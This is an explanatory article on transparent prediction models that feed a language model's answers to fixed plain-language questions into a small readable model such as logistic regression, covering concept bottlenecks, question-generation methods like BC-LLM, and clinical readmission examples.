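# Transparent models whose features are questions answered by a language model

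## How a model built on answered questions works

A question-based prediction model estimates an outcome from a text in two stages. First, a language model answers a fixed list of plain-language questions about the text, such as "Does this patient live alone?" Then a statistical model small enough for a person to read in full turns the answers into a prediction. Since 2023, researchers have used this design to predict hospital readmission from doctors' notes, to classify news stories and film reviews, and to predict brain activity in people listening to podcasts. A person can understand what each input to the statistical model means, but can't read the much larger language model that produces those inputs.

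### Turning a text into numbers

Statistical models calculate with numbers, and each number that describes an input is called a feature. A model of house prices, for example, can use a house's floor area and age as they are. A text, such as the discharge note a doctor writes when a patient leaves hospital, doesn't come as a set of numbers, so someone has to choose numbers to represent it.

The simplest remedy is to count words. Each word in the vocabulary becomes a feature, and its value is the number of times the word occurs in the note. The model is readable because every weight belongs to a word, but it is crude. "Smokes daily" and "never smokes" add the same amount to the count for "smokes", and a note about a widow with no family nearby adds nothing to the count for "alone". Such models can also be very large. In *CHiLL*, McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023) tested one with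 a vocabulary of 30,000 words. A person could inspect each of its 30,000 weights and still not understand the model as a whole.

Neural networks represent a text with an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers computed from the whole text, which is usually more accurate. BERT, a widely used network from 2018, produces 768 numbers. Word order and context affect the entire list, but no single number corresponds to smoking or to living alone, so a doctor can't learn anything about the patient from the weights of a model built on it. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) add that this lack of transparency is most harmful in fields such as neuroscience, where the goal is interpretation.

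Feature questions are an attempt to combine context with readability. A language model answers them. This is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to estimate which word is likely to come next, and it replies to a request by producing one likely word after another. The text a user gives it is called the prompt. The prompt in *Paging Dr. GPT* (2025), which extracts information from discharge notes, is typical. It contains some context, the note, three questions, and instructions on the format of the answers. The format matters because a program has to convert thousands of replies into numbers without a person reading them. The analyst adds a new feature by writing a new question.

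### From answers to a prediction

Call the text x and the feature questions q1 to qd. The answering model, meaning the language model that reads the text, replies to each question, and the replies become the answers a1(x) to ad(x). In the plainest version a "yes" becomes 1 and a "no" becomes 0. The final model then combines the answers. Very often it is a logistic regression, which gives each question a weight and adds up the weights of the questions with a "yes":

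p(y = 1) = sigmoid(w0 + w1·a1(x) + w2·a2(x) + … + wd·ad(x))

Here y = 1 means the outcome occurs, and w0 is the starting value when every answer is "no". The sum in the brackets is the log-odds of the outcome, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it occurs to the probability that it does not. The log-odds can be any number, so the sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. A sum of zero gives a probability of 50%.

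To find the weights, an analyst collects past texts with known outcomes, has the answering model answer every question about every text, and runs a fitting routine that searches for the weights that make those outcomes most probable. The routine usually penalises large weights to reduce the fitting of chance patterns in the data. Fitting does not change the answering model. Benara and colleagues note that the analyst only needs to send prompts and receive replies, so the method also works with commercial language models whose internals are secret.

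An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a hospital wants to know which patients will be back within 30 days, and that three questions about the discharge note go into this model:

log-odds of readmission = −2.0 + 1.2 (lives alone) + 0.8 (missed medication) + 0.5 (smokes)

A patient who lives alone, has missed medication and does not smoke scores −2.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 0, a risk of 50%. If the note mentions the missed medication in an awkward phrase and the answering model wrongly returns "no", the score drops to −0.8 and the risk to 31%. The final model's arithmetic is still correct, so a doctor who looks only at the weights will not find the error.

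| Lives alone | Missed medication | Smokes | Log-odds | Risk of readmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 0.0 | 50% |
| yes | no | no | −0.8 | 31% |
| no | yes | no | −1.2 | 23% |
| no | no | no | −2.0 | 12% |

The lower two rows show the same mistake for a patient who lives with family. It again lowers the log-odds by 0.8, but the predicted risk falls by 11 percentage points instead of 19. How much a wrong answer changes the predicted risk therefore depends on the other answers as well as on the weight.

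Researchers commonly score such models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who returned gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUROC and still overstate every patient's risk.

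Real readmission models have AUROCs near the bottom of that range. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) started with a hospital's model for heart-failure patients, which used laboratory values and other charted measurements and had an AUROC of 0.60. They added the answers to four questions about the clinical notes and reached 0.64 on 500 patients not used for fitting. A comparison model based on word counts reached 0.52. The 95% interval around 0.64 runs from 0.58 to 0.70, so the gain over the hospital's model is plausible but not yet established.

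### Concept bottleneck models

The two-stage design belongs to a larger family, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named and defined in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One function, g, maps the input to a set of concepts that people have named in advance, and another, f, maps the concepts to the prediction, so the whole model is f(g(x)). The concepts are a "bottleneck" because the input can affect the prediction only through them. In a question-based model, the answering model is g and the logistic regression is f. *Measuring What Matters*, a benchmark paper from June 2026, still describes the same two parts, calling them "concept detectors" and the "front-end model".

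Koh and colleagues wanted a model that a specialist could correct. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the X-ray can change that one value and see how the prediction changes. In the readmission example, a nurse who knows about the missed pills can change the "no" to "yes" and return the prediction to 50%. Such a correction changes only a value inside the model. Setting "lives alone" to "no" shows what the model would predict for a patient with that answer, but it isn't evidence that finding the patient a flatmate would prevent a readmission.

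Corrections make sense only if the values in the bottleneck track the concepts, so Koh and colleagues measured the accuracy of both the concepts and the final prediction. On 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts, their best bottleneck models predicted the severity of arthritis slightly better than an ordinary network did (a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on the severity scale). On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the bottleneck raised the error rate from 17.5% to between 19.9% and 24.3%, depending on how they trained it. The readable layer's effect on accuracy thus varies with the task, and presumably with how much of the task the chosen concepts cover. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) questions whether the layer confines information as its name implies.

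In those experiments, people had to label every concept in the training data, and the network learned g from their labels. A language model can answer a new question without labelled examples, which removes most of that work. But training labels can also be used to test the concepts, so a team that skips the labelling cannot measure how accurate the answers are until it collects reference answers from people or records.

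### Origins

Koh and colleagues trace the bottleneck idea to 2009 systems that recognised faces and animals. Neural networks without a concept layer soon overtook these systems in accuracy. Researchers began reviving the idea with language models in 2023. That year, McInerney and colleagues used a language model to extract clinical features for logistic regression, and *Tree Prompting*, by Morris, Singh and colleagues, arranged prompts as the branches of a decision tree. In 2024, Benara and colleagues applied embeddings made of yes/no answers to brain scans. Feng and colleagues then had a language model propose the questions as well as answer them.

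Bin Yu's statistics group at Berkeley has a personal tie to this work, though Yu did not co-write any of the four papers. Yu supervised the doctorate of Chandan Singh, who co-wrote three of them, according to Singh's page at Microsoft Research. Yu also mentored Yan Shuo Tan, one of Feng's co-authors.

### The case for readable models

The best-known argument for using a small final model, rather than a large network whose predictions a separate method explains afterwards, comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose work Feng and colleagues cite. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that people should not rely on such explanations where a decision can seriously harm someone. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for any human to understand, or one that its owner keeps secret. An explanation of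 a black box is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. It cannot be completely faithful, because then the original would be unnecessary. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person who receives an explanation cannot tell which kind of case theirs is.

Even an imitation that matches all of a model's predictions may reach them in a different way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that imitates COMPAS can use race even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history. ProPublica's analysis could not determine whether COMPAS itself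 depended on race.

Rudin also argues that a readable model can predict as well as a black box. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model of three rules about age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin suggests that the law might forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good readable model exists.

Rudin makes the claim about accuracy chiefly for structured data whose features already mean something, such as a person's age or number of arrests. A discharge note has no such features until somebody extracts them. Feng and colleagues accept that standard concept bottleneck models lose a good deal of accuracy, and Koh and colleagues' results on birds also suggest this. Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's power grid suggests a partial remedy. Different algorithms differed by at most 1%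 on a fixed dataset, while reading the model, finding faults in the data and reworking the features brought significant gains. Questions in plain language suit that kind of revision because an analyst who dislikes a feature can rewrite it. But the features now come from a language model, which is a black box by Rudin's own definition.

### Three things a reader may want to see

A question-based model can be transparent about which questions it uses, how it combines the answers, and how it arrives at each answer. A model may be transparent in one of these ways but not in another. *ClinStructor* (2025) converts clinical texts into answers to as many as 50 questions, all of them readable, but a fine-tuned language model (one with further training for the task) makes the prediction. A reader can therefore see which information went in, but not how much each answer affected the prediction. In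 some of the trees that Morris and colleagues built, the branching is visible, but the prompts at the branches are strings of sample texts with labels, so it is hard to tell what question each branch represents.

When a logistic regression uses the answers to written questions, readers can see the questions and their weights, but not how the language model reached each answer. McInerney and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own method, saying that how the language model infers a feature "remains opaque". How much this matters depends on the question. *Paging Dr. GPT* reports that three broad questions, about the patient's health, risk of death and risk of readmission, predicted as well as detailed ones about each organ system. The weight on the answer to "How likely is readmission?" is visible but explains very little, because most of the predicting has already happened inside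 the language model.

Asking the language model for its reasons does not reveal how it reached its answer either. In a test on images, Feng and colleagues asked a language model "Does this image show vibrant feathers?" about a dog in rainbow-coloured wings. The model returned a probability of 0.5 and commented that the colours were vibrant but the wings had no feathers. The comment is useful because it flags a case for a person to check. By Rudin's argument, though, it is still an explanation accompanying a black box, with no guarantee that it describes the computation behind the 0.5.

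A person can often check the language model's answer. A researcher in interpretable machine learning told AIhub, a website about AI research, that a black box is enough where a human can verify or correct its output afterwards, as with the outline of an organ on a medical scan. Similarly, a nurse can check the answer to "Did the patient miss medication?" by reading the patient's note, but the note contains no fact that would settle "Is the patient at risk?"

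## Choosing the questions

A question-based model can't use information its questions don't cover, and the number of possible questions is unlimited. Feng and colleagues give the example of smoking, where an analyst could ask about current smoking, having quit, or substance use in general. Each version produces different answers and so a different final model.

Testing a candidate question costs money because the answering model has to answer it for every text before anyone can tell whether it improves the prediction. The cheapest approach is to fix the list in advance. It costs more to propose some questions, check what the final model still gets wrong, and then propose more. The questions can be written by a specialist or by a language model, called the question generator. The same model often answers them later.

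### Lists written in advance

Having a specialist write the questions takes little computing, and other specialists will usually recognise the factors they cover. McInerney and colleagues, for instance, used questions from a radiologist. Medicine had such lists long before language models. Emergency doctors use one called PECARN, which covers signs such as loss of consciousness and skull fracture, to decide which children with a head injury need a CT scan.

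Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, had a language model extract PECARN's factors from the notes of two children's emergency departments. The resulting model predicted brain injury with an AUROC of 0.75. To imitate an expert who brainstorms once and never revises, they combined factors that PECARN's designers had considered with suggestions from OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for doctors. A model using this longer list reached an AUROC of 0.88. PECARN's designers wanted a rule that misses almost no injuries, so a ranking score like AUROC understates its value, but the gap still suggests that a short expert list can miss a lot of information in the notes.

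A question generator can write a much longer list from only a few prompts. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) prompted ChatGPT once for each class in a dataset. For DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia texts in 14 classes, this produced 476 concepts. Checking every concept against each of the 560,000 training texts, with one call per pair, would take an answering model about 267 million calls. Sun and colleagues avoided these calls by using a small embedding model to score each text's similarity to each concept, which is fast but does not answer a question. Putting many questions into one prompt also reduces the number of calls, but the answering model can handle only a limited number reliably at once.

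A short list of concepts can work better than a long one. On bird photographs, Feng and colleagues found that a model choosing from 370 ready-made concepts named the right species 55.5% of the time. Accuracy was 64.0% with a list of at most ten concepts, written after the generator had seen which descriptive phrases went with which species. Even a single prompt therefore works better when it includes some evidence from the data.

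Some researchers still prefer to stop after one pass. *ClinStructor* extracts all its features in a single step, arguing that repeated rounds over a full dataset use too many resources for real clinical records. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) has a language model propose features and adds the ten best to a table's ordinary columns. On every dataset tested, the most influential feature came from the language model. One of these features rated the spelling and capitalisation of a title, which a person designing the table might well not have thought to record.

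### Revising the list after errors

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Text Bottleneck Model, the early form of revision. It starts with no questions and tries to add one in each of 30 rounds. A program looks for training texts that have similar answers to the existing questions but that the final model predicts badly. For example, two restaurant reviews might both praise the food and the atmosphere, but one gives three stars and the other five. The final model cannot distinguish them if it only has questions about food and atmosphere. The program gives such examples to GPT-4, which proposes a question that might separate them, perhaps about the variety of the menu. A further prompt repairs ambiguous wording. GPT-4 then answers the new question, usually with +1 for a positive answer, −1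 for a negative one and 0 for unclear or not mentioned. The program keeps the question if it improves the prediction by a set margin on 100 training texts.

Ludan and colleagues tested this on 12 datasets, mostly with 250 texts for training and 250 for testing. On three sentiment classification tasks, the question-based model averaged 89.6%, compared with 84.0% for GPT-4 when they gave it up to ten labelled examples and asked for the label directly. On six other classification tasks, GPT-4 did better, averaging 76.5% to the question-based model's 74.5%. They explain the difference by noting that sentiment splits into parts that add up, such as food, service and price. In fake news, whether a claim counts as true can depend on when somebody made it, and a weighted sum of separate answers cannot express that dependence.

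Three of the paper's authors inspected the questions selected by accuracy for six datasets and judged that 25% repeated an earlier question and 15% more or less asked for the label itself. In five runs on restaurant reviews, the mean squared error of the predicted star rating ranged from 0.29 to 0.48. The two runs with the lowest error both included a question that more or less asked for the rating, about "overall restaurant quality" or the "dining experience". Selecting by accuracy favors such questions because they improve the score, but, like "How likely is readmission?", they leave most of the predicting to the language model.

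With small datasets, adding questions can lower test performance. With only 50 training texts, performance improved up to about five questions and then fell, as the procedure began to add very specific ones such as "menu misrepresentation". Checking each question on the training texts does little to prevent this, because a question that fits quirks of those texts will pass.

Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, published in October 2026, revise a whole list at a time. The list, which they call a rubric, always holds ten yes/no questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, both proposes and answers them. Each dataset supplies 500 texts, of which 400 are for training and 100 for testing. Haiku writes a first list from the labels and some examples, and then 15 rounds follow. Each round has these steps:

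1. Haiku answers all ten questions about each training text in a single call.
2. The program fits a logistic regression on four fifths of the training texts and scores it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every fifth has had its turn (five-fold cross-validation).
3. It lists the classes that the model confuses most, with examples of the errors.
4. It computes each question's activation rate in each class, which is the share of texts with a "yes".
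5. It removes each question in turn and records the change in accuracy. This is an ablation.
6. Haiku receives all of this along with recently rejected lists. It keeps the strongest questions and replaces the ones that the ablation marked as unnecessary.
7. The new list takes over only if its cross-validation accuracy is higher.

Activation rates reveal questions that are relevant but don't help tell classes apart. In an emotion-recognition task, the first list included a question about exclamation marks, which occur in angry, happy and surprised comments. The search replaced it with a question about threats and aggressive action, which point to anger. Ablation reveals questions that add nothing to the other nine. But if two questions are nearly equivalent, removing either one doesn't hurt performance, so both look unnecessary even when the model needs one of them.

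The test results, in percent correct, were:

| Task | Word counts | Questions from one prompt | Questions after revision | Asking for the label directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 classes) | 80.0 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| Emotions (7 classes) | 31.3 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| Credit risk (2 classes) | 62.3 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |

Each figure is an average over three splits with only about 100 test texts each. At 69% accuracy, the standard error from a single split of that size is 4.6 percentage points. Chance could easily explain differences of one to four points in the table, including the small loss from revision on news topics and the 3.7-point gain on credit risk, but it could not easily explain the 18-point gap on credit risk.

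On emotions, the first accepted revision raised cross-validation accuracy by 10 to 12 points, and later rounds added little. Test accuracy rose by only 6.3 points, probably in part because choosing the best of several lists on the same texts inflates that list's cross-validation accuracy. Butler and colleagues recommend five to ten rounds. Ten rounds take 5,010 calls to the language model, compared with 501 for a list from one prompt. Afterwards, both kinds of model need one call per new text, so the extra 4,500 or so calls matter little if the model will process many thousands of texts. They are wasted on a task like news topics, where the first list already covers the obvious distinctions.

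### Asking for the label directly

A language model that can answer questions about a text can also be asked directly for the text's class, so every question-based model has an obvious alternative. On news topics, asking directly works clearly better. It scored 89.7% against 81.3% for the question-based model in Butler and colleagues' test, and 90.8% against 86.0% in Ludan and colleagues' test on texts from the same news collection. The language model uses "sports" and "business" in much the same way as the people who labelled the articles, and ten yes/no answers leave out information that it could have used.

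On credit risk, by contrast, the logistic regression built on the questions beat asking Haiku directly by 18 points, but some of that gap must come from labelled data rather than from the questions. The regression learned its weights from 400 labelled applicants, whereas Haiku had seen none and labelled 81% of applicants as "at risk" when the true share was half. The texts were also just a table of credit figures written out in words. The strongest question in the final list is whether an applicant's revolving debt figure is above 40, which one line of code could check in the original column. Butler and colleagues did not report an ordinary model fitted to the table's columns, so their result does not show that a lender would gain anything from the language model.

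The results do support the conclusion that direct questioning fails when a label follows a local convention. The emotion dataset groups 28 kinds of emotion into seven, and a lender's definition of "at risk" depends on its own records. A final model learns such conventions from labelled examples, but so can a fine-tuned language model, which is the stronger baseline. In Ludan and colleagues' tests, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 averaged 90.0% on the three sentiment tasks, almost the same as the question-based model. On the six other tasks, it averaged 82.3% and the question-based model 74.5%. On tasks like those six, a readable model needs some justification other than accuracy.

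### Accepting and rejecting questions by a statistical rule

Text Bottleneck Models never remove a question once they have accepted it, and their question generator works from only the few errors that fit in a prompt. Feng and colleagues (2024) designed BC-LLM to avoid both problems. It uses a fixed number of questions, usually between four and ten, and repeatedly tries to replace one of them. Because the method is Bayesian, it produces a collection of question lists rather than a single best list. A question that the data strongly support should appear in most of them. BC-LLM predicts a new case by averaging over the collection.

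Before the search, a language model writes key phrases for every text, such as "diabetes" or "chronic kidney disease". These are rough tags, and their purpose is to summarise thousands of notes in a form that fits into one prompt. A logistic regression finds the phrases that best predict the outcome, and the generator turns them into a starting list of questions. The search then goes through the list several times, and at each position it does the following:

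1. It drops the current question and splits the data at random into two halves.
2. On one half, it fits a logistic regression that contains the remaining questions and all the key phrases. Phrases with large weights carry information that the remaining questions miss.
3. The generator sees the top phrases and proposes replacements, typically ten. If "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury" rank high, it might propose "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?"
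4. The answering model answers all the candidates in one prompt per text.
5. The other half of the data decides whether a candidate replaces the dropped question.

The decision in the last step follows the Metropolis rule, a standard tool for drawing samples from a complicated probability distribution. With a single candidate, the search accepts it with probability

α = min(1, p(y_held-out | y_seen, new list) / p(y_held-out | y_seen, old list))

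Here y_seen denotes the outcomes in the half that the generator's summary used, and y_held-out denotes those in the other half. Each term is a held-out likelihood, the probability of the second half's outcomes under a model that has learned from the first half. The calculation averages over all plausible weights instead of using one fitted set.

Suppose the old list has a held-out log-likelihood of −240 and the new one −242. The ratio is e^(−2), or 0.135, so the search accepts the worse list 13.5% of the time. It would always accept a new list that scored −239, and would accept one that scored −250 about once in 22,000 times. Occasionally accepting a worse list lets the search leave a list that no single replacement can improve. It also makes the search spend more time on lists that the data support better. With ten candidates, the program first draws one, favouring those with high held-out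 likelihoods, and then applies a longer version of the same ratio.

Splitting the data is a compromise between two simpler designs. A generator given no data proposes mostly irrelevant questions, and the search wastes its steps rejecting them. If the generator is given all the data, and its proposals are treated as draws from the correct Bayesian posterior, the acceptance probability is always 1, so even bad proposals are accepted. Giving the generator half the data helps it propose relevant questions and leaves the other half to test them.

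The number of model calls grows with the number of texts, questions and passes through the list. For 1,000 patients, four questions and five passes, the method makes about 20,000 calls to the answering model, plus the calls for key phrases. That is about 20 calls per text, twice as many as ten rounds of Butler and colleagues' procedure would take, but far fewer than asking hundreds of questions one at a time.

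### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Feng and colleagues prove that, with enough data, BC-LLM finds the best questions even if the generator is a poor guide. The meaning of "best" is crucial here. For a list of questions c, they define

L(c) = max over θ of E[log p(Y | X, θ, c)]

where θ stands for the weights of the logistic regression and E for the average over the whole population. L(c) is therefore the highest average log-likelihood that any weights could achieve with those questions, and the best list is the one with the highest L. The theorem states that as the number of examples grows, the share of time that the search spends on the best list in the long run approaches 1.

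One condition is that a single list is best by a clear margin, ignoring the order of its questions. Another is that, for any current list, the generator has at least some fixed chance of proposing a missing question from the best list, and that this question is also the best available replacement. The generator can therefore propose many useless questions, but no amount of data will help if it never proposes a question about an important factor.

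The probability in the definition of L depends on the answering model's answers, including the wrong ones. Suppose living alone raises the risk of readmission, but the answering model misses half of the patients who live alone, while it reliably recognises whether a note mentions visitors. The list with the highest L may then include a question about visitors and none about living alone. BC-LLM would converge on that list, and the theorem would still hold. The guarantee covers bad proposals but not wrong answers, although the paper's abstract promises rigorous inference despite language models' tendency to make things up.

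The theorem also describes an endless search on an ever larger dataset. In the experiments, the search made about five passes and kept the last 20 lists, after a first pass that took the best candidate each time. "History of drug use" appears in 76% of the lists for hospital readmission, which is a rough sign of support rather than a precise probability.

### How well the statistical search works

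Feng and colleagues first tested BC-LLM on telling apart bird species within the same family, using photographs of 200 species from 37 families. They hid the species names and did not tell the generator that it was looking for differences between birds. BC-LLM was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 64.0% for questions written in one step from key phrases and 53.8% for questions added after errors. Models built on 312 features that people had labelled reached 65.8%, and ResNet50, an ordinary image network, reached 66.4%. The 95% interval for BC-LLM runs from 61.4% to 74.7%, so its lead over the models with labelled features and ResNet50 is uncertain.

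Those results came from GPT-4o-mini. When Feng and colleagues repeated the test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, BC-LLM still led with 66.5%, but adding questions after errors (64.0%) beat the one-step list (58.3%). The ranking of the simpler methods may therefore depend on the language model.

The next experiment used real hospital notes but generated artificial outcomes from five questions, about alcohol, smoking, recreational drugs, unemployment and retirement, so the correct questions were known. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as a model given those five questions from the start. The test was fairly easy, because each "yes" changed the log-odds by 4 or 5, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 55 or more, and few real risk factors are anywhere near that strong. The scoring was also lenient, since a question counted as correct if its answers had a correlation above 0.5 with the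 answers to a true question. Even with 800 notes, the search kept several versions of the smoking question because the data could not separate them. This is sensible, but it shows how easily real questions violate the theorem's condition that there is a single best list.

The most realistic of the three tests is the hospital readmission model described earlier, where BC-LLM's four questions raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.64. A one-step list and a list built from errors each reached only 0.59, though the intervals overlap heavily. Four clinicians then rated the questions from 1 to 3 for relevance to readmission without knowing which method had produced them. BC-LLM's questions averaged 2.5, and no other method exceeded 2.1. The clinicians liked that some questions suggested an action, such as making sure follow-up appointments were scheduled. Their ratings don't measure whether the language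 model answered the questions correctly. One of the more frequent questions, about a "complex medical history", is so broad that two doctors could easily answer it differently.

BC-LLM makes most sense when nobody knows in advance which factors matter and the final model must stay very small. If the important factors are well known, a one-step list will probably find most of them with far fewer calls.

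### Collecting features from comparisons

The revision methods and BC-LLM all need known outcomes to choose their questions. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, October 2026) starts from differences between texts and needs no outcomes until the final model. A language model reads two texts and describes in its own words how they differ and which text is stronger in each respect. After many comparisons, another language model call groups the descriptions into a shared list of features. Each text then needs a graded score on each feature, rather than a yes or no.

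The scores come from a statistical model of how the language model compares. Let Δ be the difference between two texts' true scores on a feature, and let σ be the sigmoid function. The model assumes that

P(the feature comes up) = σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ)

P(the text shown first wins, if the feature comes up) = σ(Δ + β)

The term log(2 cosh Δ) grows with the size of the difference, whichever text is ahead. The number γ measures how readily the language model mentions the feature, and β measures its preference for the text in first position. With γ = −2 and β = 0, for example, two equally experienced applicants would prompt a remark about experience 21% of the time. If the first applicant's score were higher by 2, the model would remark on experience 50% of the time, and 88% of those remarks would favour that applicant. The absence of a remark therefore suggests that the two texts are similar.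 Arnaudo and colleagues prove that, for a single feature, the estimated scores approach the true ones when the language model compares every pair of texts, but in practice they have it compare only some of the pairs.

A reliability filter then estimates, for each feature, what fraction of the spread in scores reflects real differences between texts rather than estimation noise. It removes features for which this fraction is below a threshold, and features whose scores the comparisons do not determine well.

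To test the method, they generated 200 cover letters for a real job advertisement and planted 16 relevant features in them, such as years of experience and level of education. The method recovered all 16. GPT-5.4 recovered 13 when given all the letters in one prompt. Spending more on scoring did not help, so it had missed the other three when reading the letters. The filter cut the list from 32 features to 21. When a language model scored the features, 14 matched exactly one planted feature both before and after filtering, so the filter discarded none of the clean matches. The procedure cost $3.45, compared with $0.26 for the single prompt.

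The advantage shrinks on real data. Arnaudo and colleagues took debates from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. The task was to predict which of two replies had succeeded, so guessing gives 50%. These are the results on 800 pairs:

| Basis of the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| 29 features from comparisons | 62.6% |
| The 16 that passed the filter | 62.1% |
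| 16 features that GPT-5.4 listed without seeing any debates | 61.3% |
| 42 features that GPT-5.4 listed after reading a sample | 59.9% |
| Length of the reply | 59.3% |
| Asking the language model directly | 56.9% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about three and a half points. Dropping 13 of the 29 features barely reduced performance, which supports using the filter. But a list generated from one prompt, with no data, came within about a point of the full procedure. Comparisons are worth running when the goal is a complete inventory of how texts differ, or when outcomes are not yet available. The evidence for running them for prediction alone is weak so far.

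### Experts who steer the search

Specialists can work with a machine to choose the questions. In HACHI, a system that Feng and colleagues published in 2026, a simplified version of BC-LLM searches for questions. A team of clinicians and data scientists then reviews the questions, the weights, the answers for each patient and the cases that the model got wrong. They change the prompts or the data and run the search again. The teams needed three or four rounds, with one to two hours of review in each.

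One team wanted to predict kidney injury after general surgery. The first search reached an AUROC of 0.60. Its prompts had asked only for patient characteristics, and the team noticed that they left out the type of operation, which often matters more. Adding surgical factors raised the score to 0.70. The team then found some questions too vague for different doctors to answer consistently. Requiring definitions with examples, such as a heart rate above 100 for "tachycardia", raised the score to 0.73. On patients from a later period, the three rounds scored 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76, so most of the benefit came from adding surgical factors. A list of 30 factors from a single brainstorm reached 0.70, but only 0.67 on the later patients. Running the automatic search for longer did not significantly improve the score, which supports the view that the experts contributed something the search could not.

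The other team, working on head injuries in children, found faults in its first model despite a high AUROC of 0.92. One of the model's questions asked about a brain bleed. Doctors usually learn of a brain bleed from a CT scan, and the model is supposed to help them decide whether to order that scan. Many of the children had come from another hospital with a diagnosis already in their notes. Another question asked whether the note mentioned a standard coma scale, which reflects the doctor's writing habits more than the child's condition. After the team removed the affected patients and reworded the prompts, the AUROC fell to 0.90, a more realistic estimate of the model's performance.

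In the next model, a normal coma score raised the predicted risk. The team then allowed only questions whose weights had the sign that the language model expected. This makes the model easier to accept, but the signs of its weights are no longer independent evidence that it is right. Finally, the team found an AUROC of 0.93 at one of the two hospital sites and 0.71 at the other, which had supplied only a quarter of the patients. Giving both sites equal influence raised the lower AUROC to 0.80. Both studies used past records from a single academic medical centre, so it is unknown how well HACHI would work for a different team.

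### Signs of a poor question set

The quickest way to check a question is to count its answers. If only two notes in 500 get a "yes", its weight depends on just those two patients. A question that gets a "yes" for almost every text is usually just as useless, and Feng and colleagues instruct their generator not to propose questions like "Does the note mention this patient being sick?" But such a question can occasionally help. The final head-injury model includes the question of whether the child had head trauma. In about 5% of cases, doctors only suspected an injury that nobody had seen, and the question separates those children from the rest.

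Duplicates are pairs of questions with nearly identical or nearly opposite answers. The first kidney model had one question about renal impairment and another about having no kidney disease. Duplicates may not harm the predictions, but they make the weights misleading. If "smokes" and "uses tobacco" always have the same answer, weights of 0.5 and 0 give the same predictions as 0.25 and 0.25, or as 0.9 and −0.4. With the last pair, a reader might conclude that using tobacco protects patients. BC-LLM's prompt therefore rules out candidates whose answers would be the same as, or the opposite of, an existing question's answers more than 95% of the time.

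A missing factor is harder to find because nothing in the list of questions points to it. Clues may include texts with the same answers but different outcomes, key phrases that still predict the outcome after accounting for the answers, and poor performance at one hospital or in one group of patients. All of these depend on the factor leaving a trace in the text. If doctors rarely write down whether a patient can afford the medication, neither the errors nor the key phrases will reveal that the question is missing, and only someone who knows the patients is likely to suggest it.

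## Turning replies into numbers: yes/no answers, probabilities and leakage

The final model takes a number for each question, but the answering model replies in words. An analyst can store "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, or store the probability of a "yes". The probability usually predicts better, but some of that improvement may come from information beyond what the question covers, which makes the final model harder to understand and correct.

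### Hard and soft answers

A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before it writes one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. McInerney and colleagues took the answer from the probabilities of the first token after the question. A hard answer is

a(x) = 1 if "yes" is the likeliest next token, otherwise 0

and a soft answer is

a(x) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

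If the probabilities are 0.45 for "yes", 0.30 for "no" and 0.25 for everything else, the hard answer is 1 and the soft answer is 0.45/0.75 = 0.60. With 0.30 for "yes", 0.20 for "no" and 0.40 for "The", the soft answer is still 0.60, but the hard answer is 0 because the most likely reply is a full sentence starting with "The". The soft answer is also 0.60 when "yes" has a probability of 0.003 and "no" has 0.002, even though the model would almost certainly reply with something else. P(yes) + P(no) is worth recording so that texts with a small sum can be checked.

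Some commercial services hide token probabilities, but an analyst can ask the model for a number instead. Under the BC-LLM prompt, the model answers 1 or 0, or may give a probability of "yes" if the answer isn't clear. Feng and colleagues report that it nearly always returned 1 or 0, and that a person could check the occasional probability. A probability written in the reply need not match the model's token probabilities. An analyst can also ask the same question several times with random sampling and record the share of "yes" replies. Ten repeats cost ten times as much and still leave a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

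### Long texts and long lists of questions

McInerney and colleagues used Flan-T5, an open language model from 2022, and gave it at most 512 tokens at a time. They split each text into chunks and used at most four of them. They asked every question about every chunk and kept the largest value for each question. Taking the maximum makes sense for "Does this patient have a pacemaker?", because one mention anywhere is enough.

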